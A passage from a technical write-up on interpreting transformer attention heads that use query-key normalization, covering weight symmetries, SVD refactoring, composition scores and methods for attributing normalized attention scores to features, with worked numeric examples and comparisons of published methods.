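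$$\begin{pmatrix} a_1 & 0\\ 0 & a_2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta\\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} b_1 & 0\\ 0 & b_2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} a_1b_1\cos\theta & -a_1b_2\sin\theta\\ a_2b_1\sin\theta & a_2b_2\cos\theta\end{pmatrix}.$$

At an angle of zero, only the entries of $\Gamma$, $a_1b_1$ and $a_2b_2$, matter. At any other angle, the cross products $a_1b_2$ and $a_2b_1$ also matter, and $\Gamma$ doesn't contain them. For example, a head with query gains (2, 1) and key gains (1, 2) has the same $\Gamma$ as a head with query gains (1, 1) and key gains (2, 2). After a quarter turn, the first head's off-diagonal entries have sizes 4 and 1, while the second's both have size 2.

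An analyst should therefore multiply each gain vector into its own projection. Merging the two gain vectors is safe only if the diagonal matrix of one of them commutes with the rotation, which requires equal gains within every pair of rotated coordinates. The single scalar gain in *IMU-1* meets this condition. Checking it in other models requires knowing which coordinates form a pair. Hugging Face's usual rotary code pairs coordinate $m$ with $m + d/2$ rather than with its neighbour.

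### Two heads with the same $W_{QK}$

In a standard head without rotary encoding, different pairs of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ can produce the same scores. For any invertible $M$, replacing $W_Q$ with $W_Q M$ and $W_K$ with $W_K M^{-T}$ leaves every score unchanged, because the product $W_Q M M^{-1} W_K^T$ is still $W_{QK}$. Analysts therefore mostly study the product rather than its factors.

Methods that analyze the query and key matrices separately can give badly wrong results. Kim (2026, *Same Function, Different Gradients*) multiplied heads' query matrices by positive numbers and divided their key matrices by the same numbers, which preserves the model's predictions but changes its gradients. In one text classifier, ranking heads by gradient size then gave two sets of 22 heads to prune that differed by four heads. One pruned model had 94.84% accuracy and the other had 50.92%, close to chance on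 a two-way task.

Under normalization, the same substitution changes what the model computes. The query's denominator becomes the root of $\tfrac1d x_i^T W_Q M M^T W_Q^T x_i$, which generally differs from the original. Take two heads with two-dimensional queries and keys, unit gains and no rotary encoding:

- Head A has $W_Q = W_K = I$.
- Head B has $W_Q = \mathrm{diag}(3, 1)$ and $W_K = \mathrm{diag}(\tfrac13, 1)$.

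Both have $W_{QK} = I$. Suppose the residual stream is (2, 3) at the query position, (1, 0) at one key position, and (0, 1) at another.

| Head | Score for (1, 0) | Score for (0, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A or B without normalization | 1.41 | 2.12 |
| A with normalization | 0.78 | 1.18 |
| B with normalization | 1.26 | 0.63 |

Head B triples the first coordinate of the query and cuts the first coordinate of the key to a third. Without normalization, these two changes cancel. Normalization brings the short key $(\tfrac13, 0)$ up to full length, but the query (6, 3) still points more along the first axis than the second. As a result, head B attends more to the first position and head A to the second.

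*Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation* gives a rough idea of how much this can matter. It added headwise normalization with unit gains to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which was originally trained without it, and then trained the model on images and text. At the first checkpoint, the model scored 11 on IFEval, a test of instruction following, compared with 59.9 for the original model. It continued to score lower than a version trained the same way without the added norm. Image training also lowers this score, so the norm does not account for the whole drop.

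### Which changes remain harmless

A change to $W_Q$ leaves the scores the same on every input only if it scales the query's denominator by the same factor each time. It must therefore preserve the relative lengths of all queries, so $M$ has to be a rotation or reflection multiplied by a constant. The core must also stay the same, so $M$ can mix only coordinates with equal gain products. The table assumes positive gains and full-rank weight matrices.

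| Head | Changes that leave every score the same |
| --- | --- |
| Standard, no rotary encoding | Any invertible $M$ on $W_Q$, with $M^{-T}$ on $W_K$ |
| Standard, rotary encoding | In each rotated pair, a shared rotation, and a rescaling of one matrix that the other undoes |
| Headwise normalization, equal gain products | A shared rotation or reflection, and any positive rescaling of either matrix |
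| Headwise normalization, all gain products different | A sign flip of a coordinate in both matrices, and any positive rescaling of either matrix |
| Headwise normalization, rotary encoding | A shared rotation in pairs with equal query gains and equal key gains, a joint sign flip in other pairs, and any positive rescaling of either matrix |

Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, derives the first two rows. When several query heads share a key head, a rotation has to apply to the whole group. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) studies a similar restriction in the residual stream, where reordering coordinates and flipping their signs gives the same result before or after a root-mean-square norm, provided the gains are reordered to match. *Low-Interaction-Rank Learning* (2026), which covers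 models that score pairs of items with two encoders, compares normalization schemes on four criteria, including the freedom each scheme leaves.

Normalization makes individual query and key coordinates more meaningful because it leaves less freedom to change them without changing the scores. In a standard head without rotary encoding, coordinate 17 of a query has no special meaning, because an equivalent head could spread its content over all the others. Normalization with unequal gains fixes the coordinates up to sign, though this matters little if the gains are nearly equal, since a rotation then barely changes the scores. In at least one model, the largest gains matter a great deal. *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation* took the ten largest gains per layer in Qwen3-VL's query norms, key norms and pre-attention norms, and replaced them with the layer's average. Changing all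 three kinds of norm at once lowered the IFEval score by 44 points, whereas the losses from changing each kind alone added up to only 20.

### Singular value decomposition and refactoring

Many weight-based analyses start from the singular value decomposition $W_{QK} = \sum_k \sigma_k u_k v_k^T$, which pairs each query-side direction $u_k$ with a key-side direction $v_k$. *Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View* treats these pairs as candidate communication channels between tokens. To keep a single $W_{QK}$ under rotary encoding, it moves the rotations into the token vectors using the pseudoinverses of $W_Q$ and $W_K$. The gains of a normalized head can be moved into the token vectors the same way, but the normalization denominators must be computed from the original token vectors because the transformed vectors have different lengths.

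Normalization also changes what the singular values mean. Suppose $W_Q = \mathrm{diag}(10, 1)$ and $W_K = I$, with unit gains, so that the singular values are 10 and 1. In a standard head, the first channel is ten times as strong. In a normalized head, a query-side vector (1, 0) scores 1.41 with a key-side (1, 0), and (0, 1) scores the same with (0, 1). The difference appears only when both directions occur in the same query. If the query-side vector is (1, 1), the two keys score 1.41 and 0.14. A large singular value can show that a direction dominates others in the same query or key, but it does not imply that the direction produces a high score when it occurs alone.

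TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* documents an experimental option, `refactor_factored_attn_matrices`, that rewrites the model's weights and is off by default. It replaces $W_Q$ and $W_K$ with $U\sqrt{S}$ and $V\sqrt{S}$, where $U$, $S$ and $V$ hold the singular vectors and values of $W_{QK}$. The documentation justifies this on the premise that only the products $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV} = W_V W_O$ determine a head's behaviour. For head B above, all singular values are 1, so the option would give it the scores of head A and reverse its preference. The option would also apply the learned gains to the wrong coordinates. Rotary encoding is a separate reason not to use the option, because the new basis mixes coordinates that rotate at different speeds. The value and output matrices are safe to refactor in most of these models, but not in Gemma 4, which also normalizes values.

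### Composition scores

Composition scores estimate from the weights how strongly one head's output can influence a later head. Let $P$ be the matrix that turns what the earlier head reads into what it writes. For influence through the later head's keys, Elhage and colleagues use

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}\,P\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}\rVert_F\,\lVert P\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the root of the sum of squared entries. With QK normalization, the core $C(\Delta)$ should take the place of $W_{QK}$, but even then the score measures only the effect on the numerator.

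An earlier head can also affect the attention score through the normalization denominator. Suppose the later head has $W_Q = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0.01)$, $W_K = I$ and unit gains, and the earlier head writes only along the second axis. The composition score is a seemingly negligible 0.01. If the query-side and key-side inputs are both (1, 0), the attention score is 1.41. If the earlier head then adds (0, 3) at the key position, the key becomes more than three times as long and the attention score falls to 0.45. In a standard head, the attention score would not change. Also computing the size of $W_K^T P$, relative to the sizes of $W_K$ and $P$, would identify such cases. How much the earlier head matters in practice still depends on what else is in the key.

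### Comparing heads by the size of their weights

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) characterises heads by the sizes of their $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$. A small $W_{QK}$ with a large $W_{OV}$ indicates a head that attends evenly and writes a lot, such as one that counts tokens, while a large $W_{QK}$ with concentrated scores indicates selective lookup. This works for standard heads, where multiplying $W_Q$ by ten multiplies every score by ten. Under headwise normalization, the same change has no effect on the scores, so a head with tiny query weights can be as selective as one with large weights. The gains don't show which heads in a layer are more selective either, because those heads usually share them.

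Weight-level importance scores fail for the same reason. Halving $W_Q$ doubles its gradient, and $W_K$ doesn't have to change to compensate, so the problem that Kim describes gets worse. A popular alternative multiplies each weight by its gradient and adds up the products. This sum measures how fast the loss changes as the whole matrix is scaled up. Scaling a headwise-normalized $W_Q$ or $W_K$ doesn't change the loss, so the sum is zero on every input, apart from the effect of the tiny constant. A pruning method based on that sum would rate every query matrix as unimportant.

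### Layerwise normalization ties heads together

Under layerwise normalization, as in OLMo 2 and 3, each head $h$ keeps its own core, but the query denominator for all $H$ heads is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{Hd}\; x_i^T\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} W_Q^{h}\,(W_Q^{h})^T\Big)\,x_i}\,,$$

and the key heads share one like it. To compute a single head's score, an analyst needs the query and key weights of the entire layer.

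The dependence adds measurable overhead when several GPUs split a layer's heads between them, because no GPU can normalize its own queries without data from the others. In *SwiftQK*, Kim, Han and Kim (2026) measured this on four GPUs. Splitting layers this way instead of giving each GPU whole layers cut processing time by 36.2% for the original OLMo, which has no QK normalization, but by only 7.5% for OLMo 2. They reduced the overhead by exchanging only each GPU's sum of squares instead of the full vectors. This works because the other heads' queries affect a head's normalized query only through a single number, their total squared length, and the same is true of keys. The other heads can therefore only rescale all of a head's scores in a row together, or all of its scores for a given key position together.

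Relative weight size therefore matters again within a layer. Suppose 32 heads have queries of equal length and one head's $W_Q$ doubles. The sum of squares rises from 32 to 35 units, so the denominator grows by 4.6%. The doubled head's scores grow by a factor of 1.91, and the scores of the other 31 fall by 4.4%. Doubling all 32 matrices changes nothing, so sizes still can't be compared across layers. Multiplying one head's $W_Q$ by $c$ and dividing its $W_K$ by $c$ has no effect in a standard or headwise-normalized head, but here it changes the scores of every head in the layer.

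*Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation* derives the corresponding limit for a weak head. With unit gains, the length of the head's normalized query is $\sqrt{Hd}$ times its share of the layer's total query length. This equals the headwise value, $\sqrt d$, only if the share is $1/\sqrt H$, and a head with a smaller share gets compressed scores. Measurements of the last ten or so layers are consistent with this. In OLMo 3 7B, which normalizes layerwise, only 8.5% of the attention patterns put more than 88% of their weight on one position, compared with 58% in Qwen3-8B, which normalizes headwise. This comparison is weaker evidence for the compression than the algebra is, because the two models differ in many other ways and OLMoE, also layerwise, attends about as sharply by the paper's main measure as some models without QK normalization.

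### An early comparison of normalizing before and after projection

Researchers were studying how normalization affects circuits before it was widely used on queries and keys. In *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024) compared the usual design, which normalizes the residual stream before projecting it, with one that normalizes queries, keys and values after projection. They were concerned about heads that need only one kind of information. For example, a head that attends to the previous token should use position and ignore word identity. But if the model first divides the residual stream by its length, word identity still affects the result because it contributes to that length.

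They proved that normalizing before projection keeps kinds of information fully separate only if each has a constant length and all are orthogonal. Normalizing after projection requires only linear independence, but each subspace loses one degree of freedom. For example, if a head's queries read a single direction of the residual stream, its output depends on whether the value there is positive or negative, but not on how large it is.

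Menary and colleagues tested both designs in small models trained on addition. On familiar problems, the model that normalized first got 91.4% of tokens correct, and the model that normalized after got 91.0%. On problems more complex than those in training, they got 66.7% and 46.8%. In the model that normalized first, 90% of the residual-stream vectors that heads attended to had lengths within 20% of the median, which is partway to the constant lengths that the theory requires. Menary and colleagues simulated interference by adding random noise to the lengths of queries and keys. At 11% noise, 1% of sharply focused attention patterns switched to a different token, and two variants of the model reached that rate at 7.5% and 5.5% noise. They had shown mathematically that noise on the query's length alone cannot cause such a switch, which is consistent with the role of the query denominator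 described above. They did not observe interference between real features.

Models such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3 normalize both before and after the query and key projections. The earlier denominator cancels out of their attention scores, so the result for normalizing after projection applies to where these heads attend. Word identity can no longer disturb a head that reads only position, but it can still disturb a head that reads both, because word identity and position then contribute to the length of the same query. The poor generalization is less relevant to these models, which keep the earlier norm and usually don't normalize values.

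### What the weights alone still reveal

Some facts about a normalized head follow exactly from its weights. Any part of the residual stream orthogonal to the columns of $W_Q$ changes neither the query nor its denominator, so under headwise normalization it does not affect the scores from that position. Under layerwise normalization, this holds only if the part is orthogonal to the columns of every head's $W_Q$. Comparing heads by the subspaces they read is therefore safer than comparing them by the size of their weights. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) compares heads by subspaces of this kind.

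The core also gives the sign of any score, since the denominators are positive. Within one score, the terms for different pairs of features share the same two denominators, so the core gives their relative sizes but not their absolute sizes. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* tabulates how much each pair of features would add to a head's score if both were present at unit strength, and notes that the largest entries are unreliable because information about magnitudes is missing. In a normalized head, each entry would also depend on what else the query and key contain, which has to be studied through attribution on actual inputs.

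First-layer heads are an exception when the layer reads only token embeddings, because an analyst then knows every possible $x_i$ and $x_j$ in advance and can also compute both denominators. The exact score for any two tokens at any distance can then be calculated from the weights, with either headwise or layerwise normalization.

Position is another case where a weight-only result partly carries over. Bento measures how much rotary encoding can affect a head by averaging

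$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}(\Delta) - W_{QK}(0)\rVert_F^2}{\lVert W_{QK}(0)\rVert_F^2}$$

over distances of 1, 2, 4 and so on, where $W_{QK}(\Delta)$ includes the rotation for distance $\Delta$. If the result is zero, the head's scores cannot depend on position at those distances. The same holds for a normalized head once $C(\Delta)$ replaces $W_{QK}(\Delta)$, because rotation never changes the denominators.

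Nonzero values are harder to transfer to normalized heads. In four models without QK normalization, ranging from 135 million to 7 billion parameters, Bento found that low values tended to occur in induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to whatever followed it. The rank correlations ranged from −0.55 to −0.74, and the ten strongest induction heads in each model all had values in the lowest 30%. In a normalized head, the measure would give more weight to directions that $W_Q$ and $W_K$ magnify, although the denominators partly cancel that magnification. Anyone who wanted to use the correlation to find induction heads in a model such as Qwen3 would first have to measure it again there.

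## Attributing a normalized attention score to features

Running the model on a prompt gives the query and key norms, which cannot be computed from the weights alone. A normalized head's score can then be split into terms, one for each pair of query and key features, as in a standard head. However, the sizes of the terms involving a feature no longer show how the score would change without it.

### The procedure on one prompt

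The features usually come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. For one head with headwise normalization, one query position $i$ and one key position $j$, the procedure has four steps.

1. Write both residual streams as sums, $x_i = \sum_a f_a$ and $x_j = \sum_b g_b$. On each side, include the autoencoder's bias and its reconstruction error as extra terms, so that the sums are exact.
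2. Run the model and record $\mathrm{RMS}(q_i)$ and $\mathrm{RMS}(k_j)$.
3. Treat these denominators as constants and multiply out the core $C(\Delta)$ from the exact score formula, which gives one term for every pair of features:

$$t_{ab} = \frac{f_a^T\, C(\Delta)\, g_b}{\sqrt d\;\mathrm{RMS}(q_i)\,\mathrm{RMS}(k_j)} .$$

4. Add up all the terms and compare the total with the score that the model computed (the raw score, if the model also caps its scores).

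The two should agree apart from rounding, but two mistakes can make them differ. The first is computing the denominators from the autoencoder's reconstructions, whose lengths differ from those of the real vectors. The second is mixing two versions of the residual stream. If the features describe the stream before the pre-attention norm, but the recorded denominators belong to queries and keys computed after it, every term is wrong by the product of the two pre-attention denominators. Either version works if the analyst uses it throughout.

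### Why removing a feature gives a different answer

The query (3, 4) from the earlier example is the sum of the features (3, 0) and (0, 4), and the key is (1, 0). Dividing by Euclidean length keeps the numbers simple and makes the score a cosine, 3/5 = 0.6. With frozen denominators, the first feature contributes 0.6 and the second contributes 0.

Deleting the second feature shortens the query from 5 to 3 and raises the score from 0.6 to 1.0, even though these terms make the feature look irrelevant.

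As in direct logit attribution, the frozen terms divide up the observed score exactly but don't predict a removal. The prediction takes one more number. Let $s$ be the observed score, $t_a$ the total frozen contribution of query feature $a$, $r$ the recorded size of the query and $r'$ its size without the feature. The score after removal is

$$s' = (s - t_a)\,\frac{r}{r'} .$$

In the example, this is (0.6 − 0) × 5/3 = 1.0. An analyst can compute $r'$ by subtracting $W_Q^T f_a$ from the query, so finding the exact answer for one head doesn't require running the model again.

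The factor $r/r'$ is the same for every key position, so when a feature is removed from the query, frozen denominators preserve the correct ranking of positions but give the wrong sharpness of attention. Suppose two positions have scores of 6 and 4, so the first receives 88% of the attention. A feature contributes nothing to either score, but it makes up 64% of the query's squared length and is orthogonal to the rest of the query. Removing it and recomputing the denominator raises the scores to 10 and 6.7 and the first position's share to 97%, whereas frozen denominators would leave the share at 88%.

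On the key side, each position has its own factor, so removing a feature can also change the order of the scores. The denominators affect comparisons between positions even without removing a feature. Suppose the query is (1, 0) and two keys both contain the feature (1, 0), but the second also contains (0, 2). The shared feature contributes 1 to the first score but only 0.45 to the second. The feature (0, 2) causes this gap, although its own contribution is zero. A list of the top feature pairs at several positions should therefore include the key denominators.

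With layerwise normalization, the terms still sum exactly, but $r$ and $r'$ are computed from the queries of all heads together. Suppose one of 32 heads accounts for 1/32 of the layer's squared query length, and the 64% feature affects only that head. Removing the feature multiplies the layer's scores by 1.01, compared with 1.67 for that head's scores under headwise normalization. Freezing the denominators is therefore a much better approximation in OLMo 3 than in Qwen3 for a feature that affects few heads.

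The error in real heads could be large, because $W_Q$ reduces thousands of dimensions to perhaps 128, so a feature that is a small part of the residual stream can be a large part of one head's query. The best available comparison is for the norm before the output logits. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared two estimates of each head's direct effect on the correct token's logit in GPT-2 Small, one with a frozen denominator and one with the head removed and the denominator recomputed. On average, the estimates differed by 49% of the size of the true effect, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 66%. The error for queries and keys could be smaller or larger, and measuring it with the formula above takes little compute.

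### What the derivative removes

For small changes to a query, the derivative of the normalized query is

$$\frac{\partial \hat q}{\partial q} = \frac{\mathrm{diag}(\gamma_q)}{\mathrm{RMS}(q)}\left(I - \frac{q\,q^T}{\lVert q\rVert^2}\right).$$

The bracket takes any change to the query and subtracts the part that lies along the query, so only a change in the query's direction affects the score. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) proves the corresponding result for the norm before the output logits, which is that the gradient of any loss has no component along the norm's input vector. The proof needs only that rescaling the input leaves the output unchanged, so it also covers queries and keys.

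Applying the derivative to a whole feature, with $q_a = W_Q^T f_a$, gives its linearized contribution:

$$\ell_a = t_a - s\,\frac{q \cdot q_a}{\lVert q\rVert^2}.$$

The fraction is the feature's share of the query. These shares sum to one, so the linearized contributions sum to zero, whatever the score is. In the example, the second feature's share is 16/25, or 0.64. Its linearized contribution is therefore 0 − 0.6 × 0.64 = −0.384, and the first feature's is +0.384.

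Frozen denominators can give the wrong answer even for tiny changes. Weakening the feature (0, 4) by 1% raises the score by 0.0039. The derivative predicts a rise of 0.0038, while the frozen terms predict no change. For large changes, the derivative is unreliable too. It predicts that deleting (0, 4) raises the score by 0.384, close to the true 0.4. It also predicts that deleting (3, 0) lowers the score by 0.384, but the true drop is 0.6.

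In some papers, "linearizing" a norm means taking this derivative, but Baroni and colleagues use the word for freezing the denominator. The two procedures give different numbers for the same feature, so researchers need to specify which one they used.

### Choosing between the methods

Averaging the derivative over a path is a compromise between the derivative and full removal. Integrated gradients, the usual version, moves the input in small steps from a baseline to its observed value and averages the derivative along the way. Zero is a common baseline, but it works badly for a normalized query. Every point on the line from zero to $q$, except zero itself, gives the same normalized query, while the derivative grows without limit near zero. The result for each feature therefore depends heavily on the small constant that implementations add inside the square root. A real query from a contrasting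 prompt is a better baseline.

An analyst can also add the features one by one, recompute the score each time, and average each feature's effect over all possible orders. This average is the Shapley value from game theory. With many features, the analyst would have to sample orders, but each step requires only a new dot product and a new length. In the example, an empty query scores zero. Adding (3, 0) first raises the score by 1.0, and adding it second raises it by 0.6, so its Shapley value is 0.8.

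| Method | (3, 0) | (0, 4) | Sum | What the number measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen denominators | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | Part of the observed score, at the observed query length |
| Linearization | 0.38 | −0.38 | 0 | Rate of change as the feature grows |
| Recomputed removal | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.20 | Score lost by deleting only this feature |
| Average over both orders | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.60 | Average effect of adding the feature |

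Frozen terms are the natural way to find which query feature matched which key feature, since no other method here splits the score into feature pairs. A claim that a feature matters, or doesn't, requires removing the feature and recomputing the normalization. Reporting each feature's share of the query next to its frozen term is an easy safeguard, because it reveals features like the one in the example, which has a large share but a term near zero.

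### Retraining the model without the norm

Researchers can also change the model so that the denominators are constants, rather than approximating them as constants. The first attempts concerned LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean. Heimersheim's *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) replaced the denominators with averages over many tokens. This is a bigger change than freezing them at their measured values on one prompt, which leaves the score on that prompt unchanged. Replacing all of them at once broke GPT-2 beyond repair, but replacing them one at a time, with some fine-tuning after each, brought the loss back to roughly its original value.

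Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. On text filtered to resemble the fine-tuning data, the loss was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the best comparison model's. They treated the norm that feeds queries and keys separately from the one that feeds values. Removing the query-key norm caused only small spikes in the loss, and in some runs they could remove it from all layers at once. The 49% error in direct effects fell to zero once every norm was gone.

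Attribution patching, however, did not benefit. It uses a gradient to estimate what would happen if an activation came from a different prompt, and it was about as accurate in GPT-2 Small with the norms as without them, so Baroni and colleagues suspect that its errors come from other nonlinearities. Retraining also changed the models' behaviour. The proportion of heads that put at least 30% of their attention on the first token fell from 55.3% to 45.3%, and the models became overconfident. A circuit found in the retrained model therefore still has to be checked in the original.

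The closest attempt on QK normalization comes from work on saving memory. In *MLAfication*, Wang, Xie and Ji (2026) converted Qwen3 models to DeepSeek-V3's multi-head latent attention. Key normalization interferes with this conversion because its denominator varies from token to token, so they replaced the denominator with its average, one constant per layer and key head. They kept query normalization, then trained the query, key and value weights to reproduce the original model's predictions.

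At the mildest compression, the converted Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 65.35 on commonsense benchmarks, compared with 65.97 for the original. With the key norm deleted and no constant in its place, it averaged only 58.46. For Qwen3-8B, the converted model averaged 64.27, the original 64.15, and the version without the norm or constant 63.40. The modified models also had compressed keys and values and position encoding on only part of each key, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of removing the norm.

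Wang and colleagues support using a constant with a measurement from one key head in the middle of Qwen3-8B, where the average denominator stayed between 0.8185 and 0.8305 as the context grew from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. An analyst instead needs to know how much the denominator varies between tokens in the same prompt, since that variation can change the order of the keys. Still, this type of conversion is attractive for circuit analysis. If the key denominators were constant, the only remaining denominator would be the query's, which scales a whole row of scores equally, so the core alone would determine which key scores highest for any query.

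The best constant depends on the aim. Kanavalau and colleagues, who phase out norms during training, choose the constant that minimises the squared error in the normalized vectors. With equal gains, this constant is the mean size divided by the mean squared size. If half the keys have size 1 and half have size 3, it is 0.4, whereas Wang and colleagues divide by the mean size, which gives 0.5. In models of 1 to 30 million parameters, phasing out all norms except the last raised validation loss by 0.7% to 1.5%.

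One can also train a model from scratch without QK normalization. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* reports training losses of 2.25 with standard attention and 2.24 with QK normalization in its 7-billion-parameter runs. A matched pair like this would help test whether both designs learn the same circuits, but findings about a head in one model are not direct evidence about a head in the other.

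### Feature pairs from sparse autoencoders

*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) was an early paper to split attention scores into contributions from pairs of dictionary features. It studied Othello-GPT, a small transformer that predicts moves in a board game, and relied on the score being bilinear. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) used dictionaries for the queries and keys themselves and approximated the LayerNorm before them.

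Dictionaries of this second kind suit normalized heads well if they are trained on queries and keys after the norm. The score is then a dot product of two sums, so its terms add up without any recorded denominators. But each feature's strength already includes the division, so the same feature in the residual stream looks weaker when the rest of the query is longer.

Kamath and colleagues' QK attributions instead use autoencoders on the residual stream. They developed the method for plain attention layers and don't say whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, their test model, normalizes its queries and keys. They say in a footnote that the basic premise extends to all common attention architectures they know of, but the only normalization they explain how to handle is a norm *before* $W_Q$ and $W_K$, which they linearize. The premise does extend to QK normalization in that the terms still sum to the score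 when the normalization factors are frozen, but the size of a term is a worse guide to the effect of steering than it is without QK normalization.

The steering tests by Kamath and colleagues are the best evidence that feature pairs of this type can identify causes. One prompt asked whether a banana is yellow. In some heads, which they call concordance heads, the query-side "yellow" feature and key-side banana features raised the score. In others, called discordance heads, the "red" feature and banana features raised it. Suppressing "yellow" and adding "red" on the query side of these heads shifted attention from the concordance heads to the discordance heads and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Changing "No" to "Yes" took stronger steering of the concordance heads.

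Other heads can also compensate for a steered one. In the Aunt Sally experiment, Kamath and colleagues had to steer roughly 3–10% of all heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, they needed to steer fewer than half as many.

The same tests would have to be interpreted differently in a normalized head, because the effect of steering levels off. In the two-dimensional example, multiplying the feature (3, 0) by two and then by four raises the unnormalized score from 3 to 6 and 12. The normalized score rises from 0.6 to 0.83 and 0.95, and can never exceed 1. A flattening response therefore doesn't show that the model has stopped using the feature. Adding a large feature that matches none of the keys also moves every score towards zero, so an experiment needs a control that adds an unrelated direction and lengthens the query by the same amount.

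### Contrastive covariances

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, find features in queries and keys without an autoencoder. The researcher chooses a property, such as the category of a word, and collects queries along with two sets of keys. The keys $k^+$ match the query in that property, and the keys $k^-$ don't, while everything else stays the same on average. The method then computes

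$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q\,(k^+)^T] - \mathbb{E}[q\,(k^-)^T].$$

Interactions unrelated to the property cancel in $\Delta C$. A singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ gives the query directions and key directions that carry the property. The number of singular values needed to capture 99% of the sum of their squares estimates how many dimensions the property occupies.

In small heads where the correct number of dimensions was known, the method recovered it as long as the head had room for both of its properties. Lee and colleagues then applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B, which doesn't use QK normalization, and Qwen3-4B, which does. In Llama, they studied heads that pick out list items of a requested category. Each category, such as fruits or animals, occupied one dimension. Swapping the key components of a fruit and an animal in these dimensions moved much of the attention from one to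 the other, far more than swapping them in random dimensions.

They also studied prompts that list which object is in which box and then ask about one object. The object's place in the list took up two or three dimensions, and its identity took up nine or ten. Swapping both sets of components moved most of the attention to the wrong box. Projecting the query onto these dimensions splits each score into a part from the object's place in the list, a part from its identity and an unexplained remainder.

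This split relies on the score being linear in the query, which is true of a Qwen3 query only after its norm. The paper doesn't specify whether it takes its Qwen3 queries and keys from before or after the norms. The split is exact if they come from after. Otherwise, their dot product is not the score that the model used, because the gains and denominators are missing. The averages in $\Delta C$ would then also give extra weight to tokens with long queries and keys, although the model divides those lengths out.

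### ACC++

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, use ACC++ to trace attention back to earlier components. For a head that attends strongly from one token to another, ACC++ splits the residual stream into the outputs of earlier components and projects each output onto the singular vectors of $W_{QK}$. Each combination of a component and a singular vector is a candidate cause. ACC++ ranks the candidates by integrated gradients and removes them in that order, recomputing the softmax each time, until the attention weight falls below a threshold. It then repeats the process for the earlier heads it finds.

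One test was indirect object identification, in which a sentence mentions two people and the model completes it with the name of the one who receives something. In Gemma 2 2B, the average circuit had 87 components and 215 connections, compared with 688 and 7,086 for the method's predecessor. GPT-2 Small used different circuits depending on which of the two names came first. The share of connections with a reliable short description in words was 63% in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B.

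None of these models normalizes queries and keys, and neither does mGPT, which Franco and colleagues used for a multilingual version of the task. Their formula for the score is bilinear, and for Gemma 2 it also omits the soft cap. The integrated gradients in ACC++ account for competition between positions in the softmax, which comes after any normalization. Their path scales the finished scores up from zero, so they don't solve the denominator problem.

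Adapting ACC++ to Qwen3 would require recomputing the query's norm after each removal, or each key's norm on the key side. With a frozen denominator, the search on the query side could stop too early. Suppose the chosen position's score is 2 above the only other position's, and removing a candidate lowers this lead to 0.5 under the frozen calculation, which gives the position 62% of the attention. If the removal also halves the query's norm, the model divides by the smaller norm, so the lead is actually 1 and the position gets 73%.

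Franco and colleagues also checked that removing the selected signals barely changed the residual stream. The cosine similarity between the stream before and after removal was about 0.99. For a normalized head, this check should compare the queries before and after removal, and likewise the keys, because both can change a lot even when the residual stream hardly does.

### Where an intervention should enter

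To learn what a feature does in the model, one should intervene before the norm and let the model recompute the denominators. Kamath and colleagues' edits, which leave a head's values unchanged, also work for normalized heads. For a single head, editing the query or key after projection but before the norm is equivalent to editing before projection, if the edit is the feature's projection, $W_Q^T f_a$ or $W_K^T g_b$.

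Subtracting a feature's frozen part, $\gamma_q \odot W_Q^T f_a / \mathrm{RMS}(q)$, from the normalized query must lower the score by exactly $t_a$. If it doesn't, there is an error in the gains, the rotation or the scale. This makes the intervention a good test of the code, but it provides no new evidence about the model because the result follows from the algebra. The difference between this result and that of intervening before the norm is the part of the feature's effect that comes from the query's length.

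Whether the edit comes before or after the norm can change the result of an exchange like the one Lee and colleagues performed. Take the query (1, 0) and two keys of length one, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), which score 0.6 and 0.8. Exchanging their first coordinates after the norm also exchanges their scores. If the exchange comes before the norm, the keys become (0.8, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.6), and both score 0.71 once the norm rescales them to length one. A researcher who edited before the norm could conclude that the exchanged direction carries only part of the information, although only the first coordinate contributes to the numerator of the score. Editing after the norm exchanges the scores exactly, but it creates keys of lengths 1.13 and 0.85, which this head could never produce.

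Experiments that change only the length of a key are uninformative in models with QK normalization. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* exchanged key lengths between tokens in models with 190 million parameters. The loss rose by 0.188 with standard attention and by 0.00012 with QK normalization. The second result follows from the architecture and doesn't show that the tokens were equally important.

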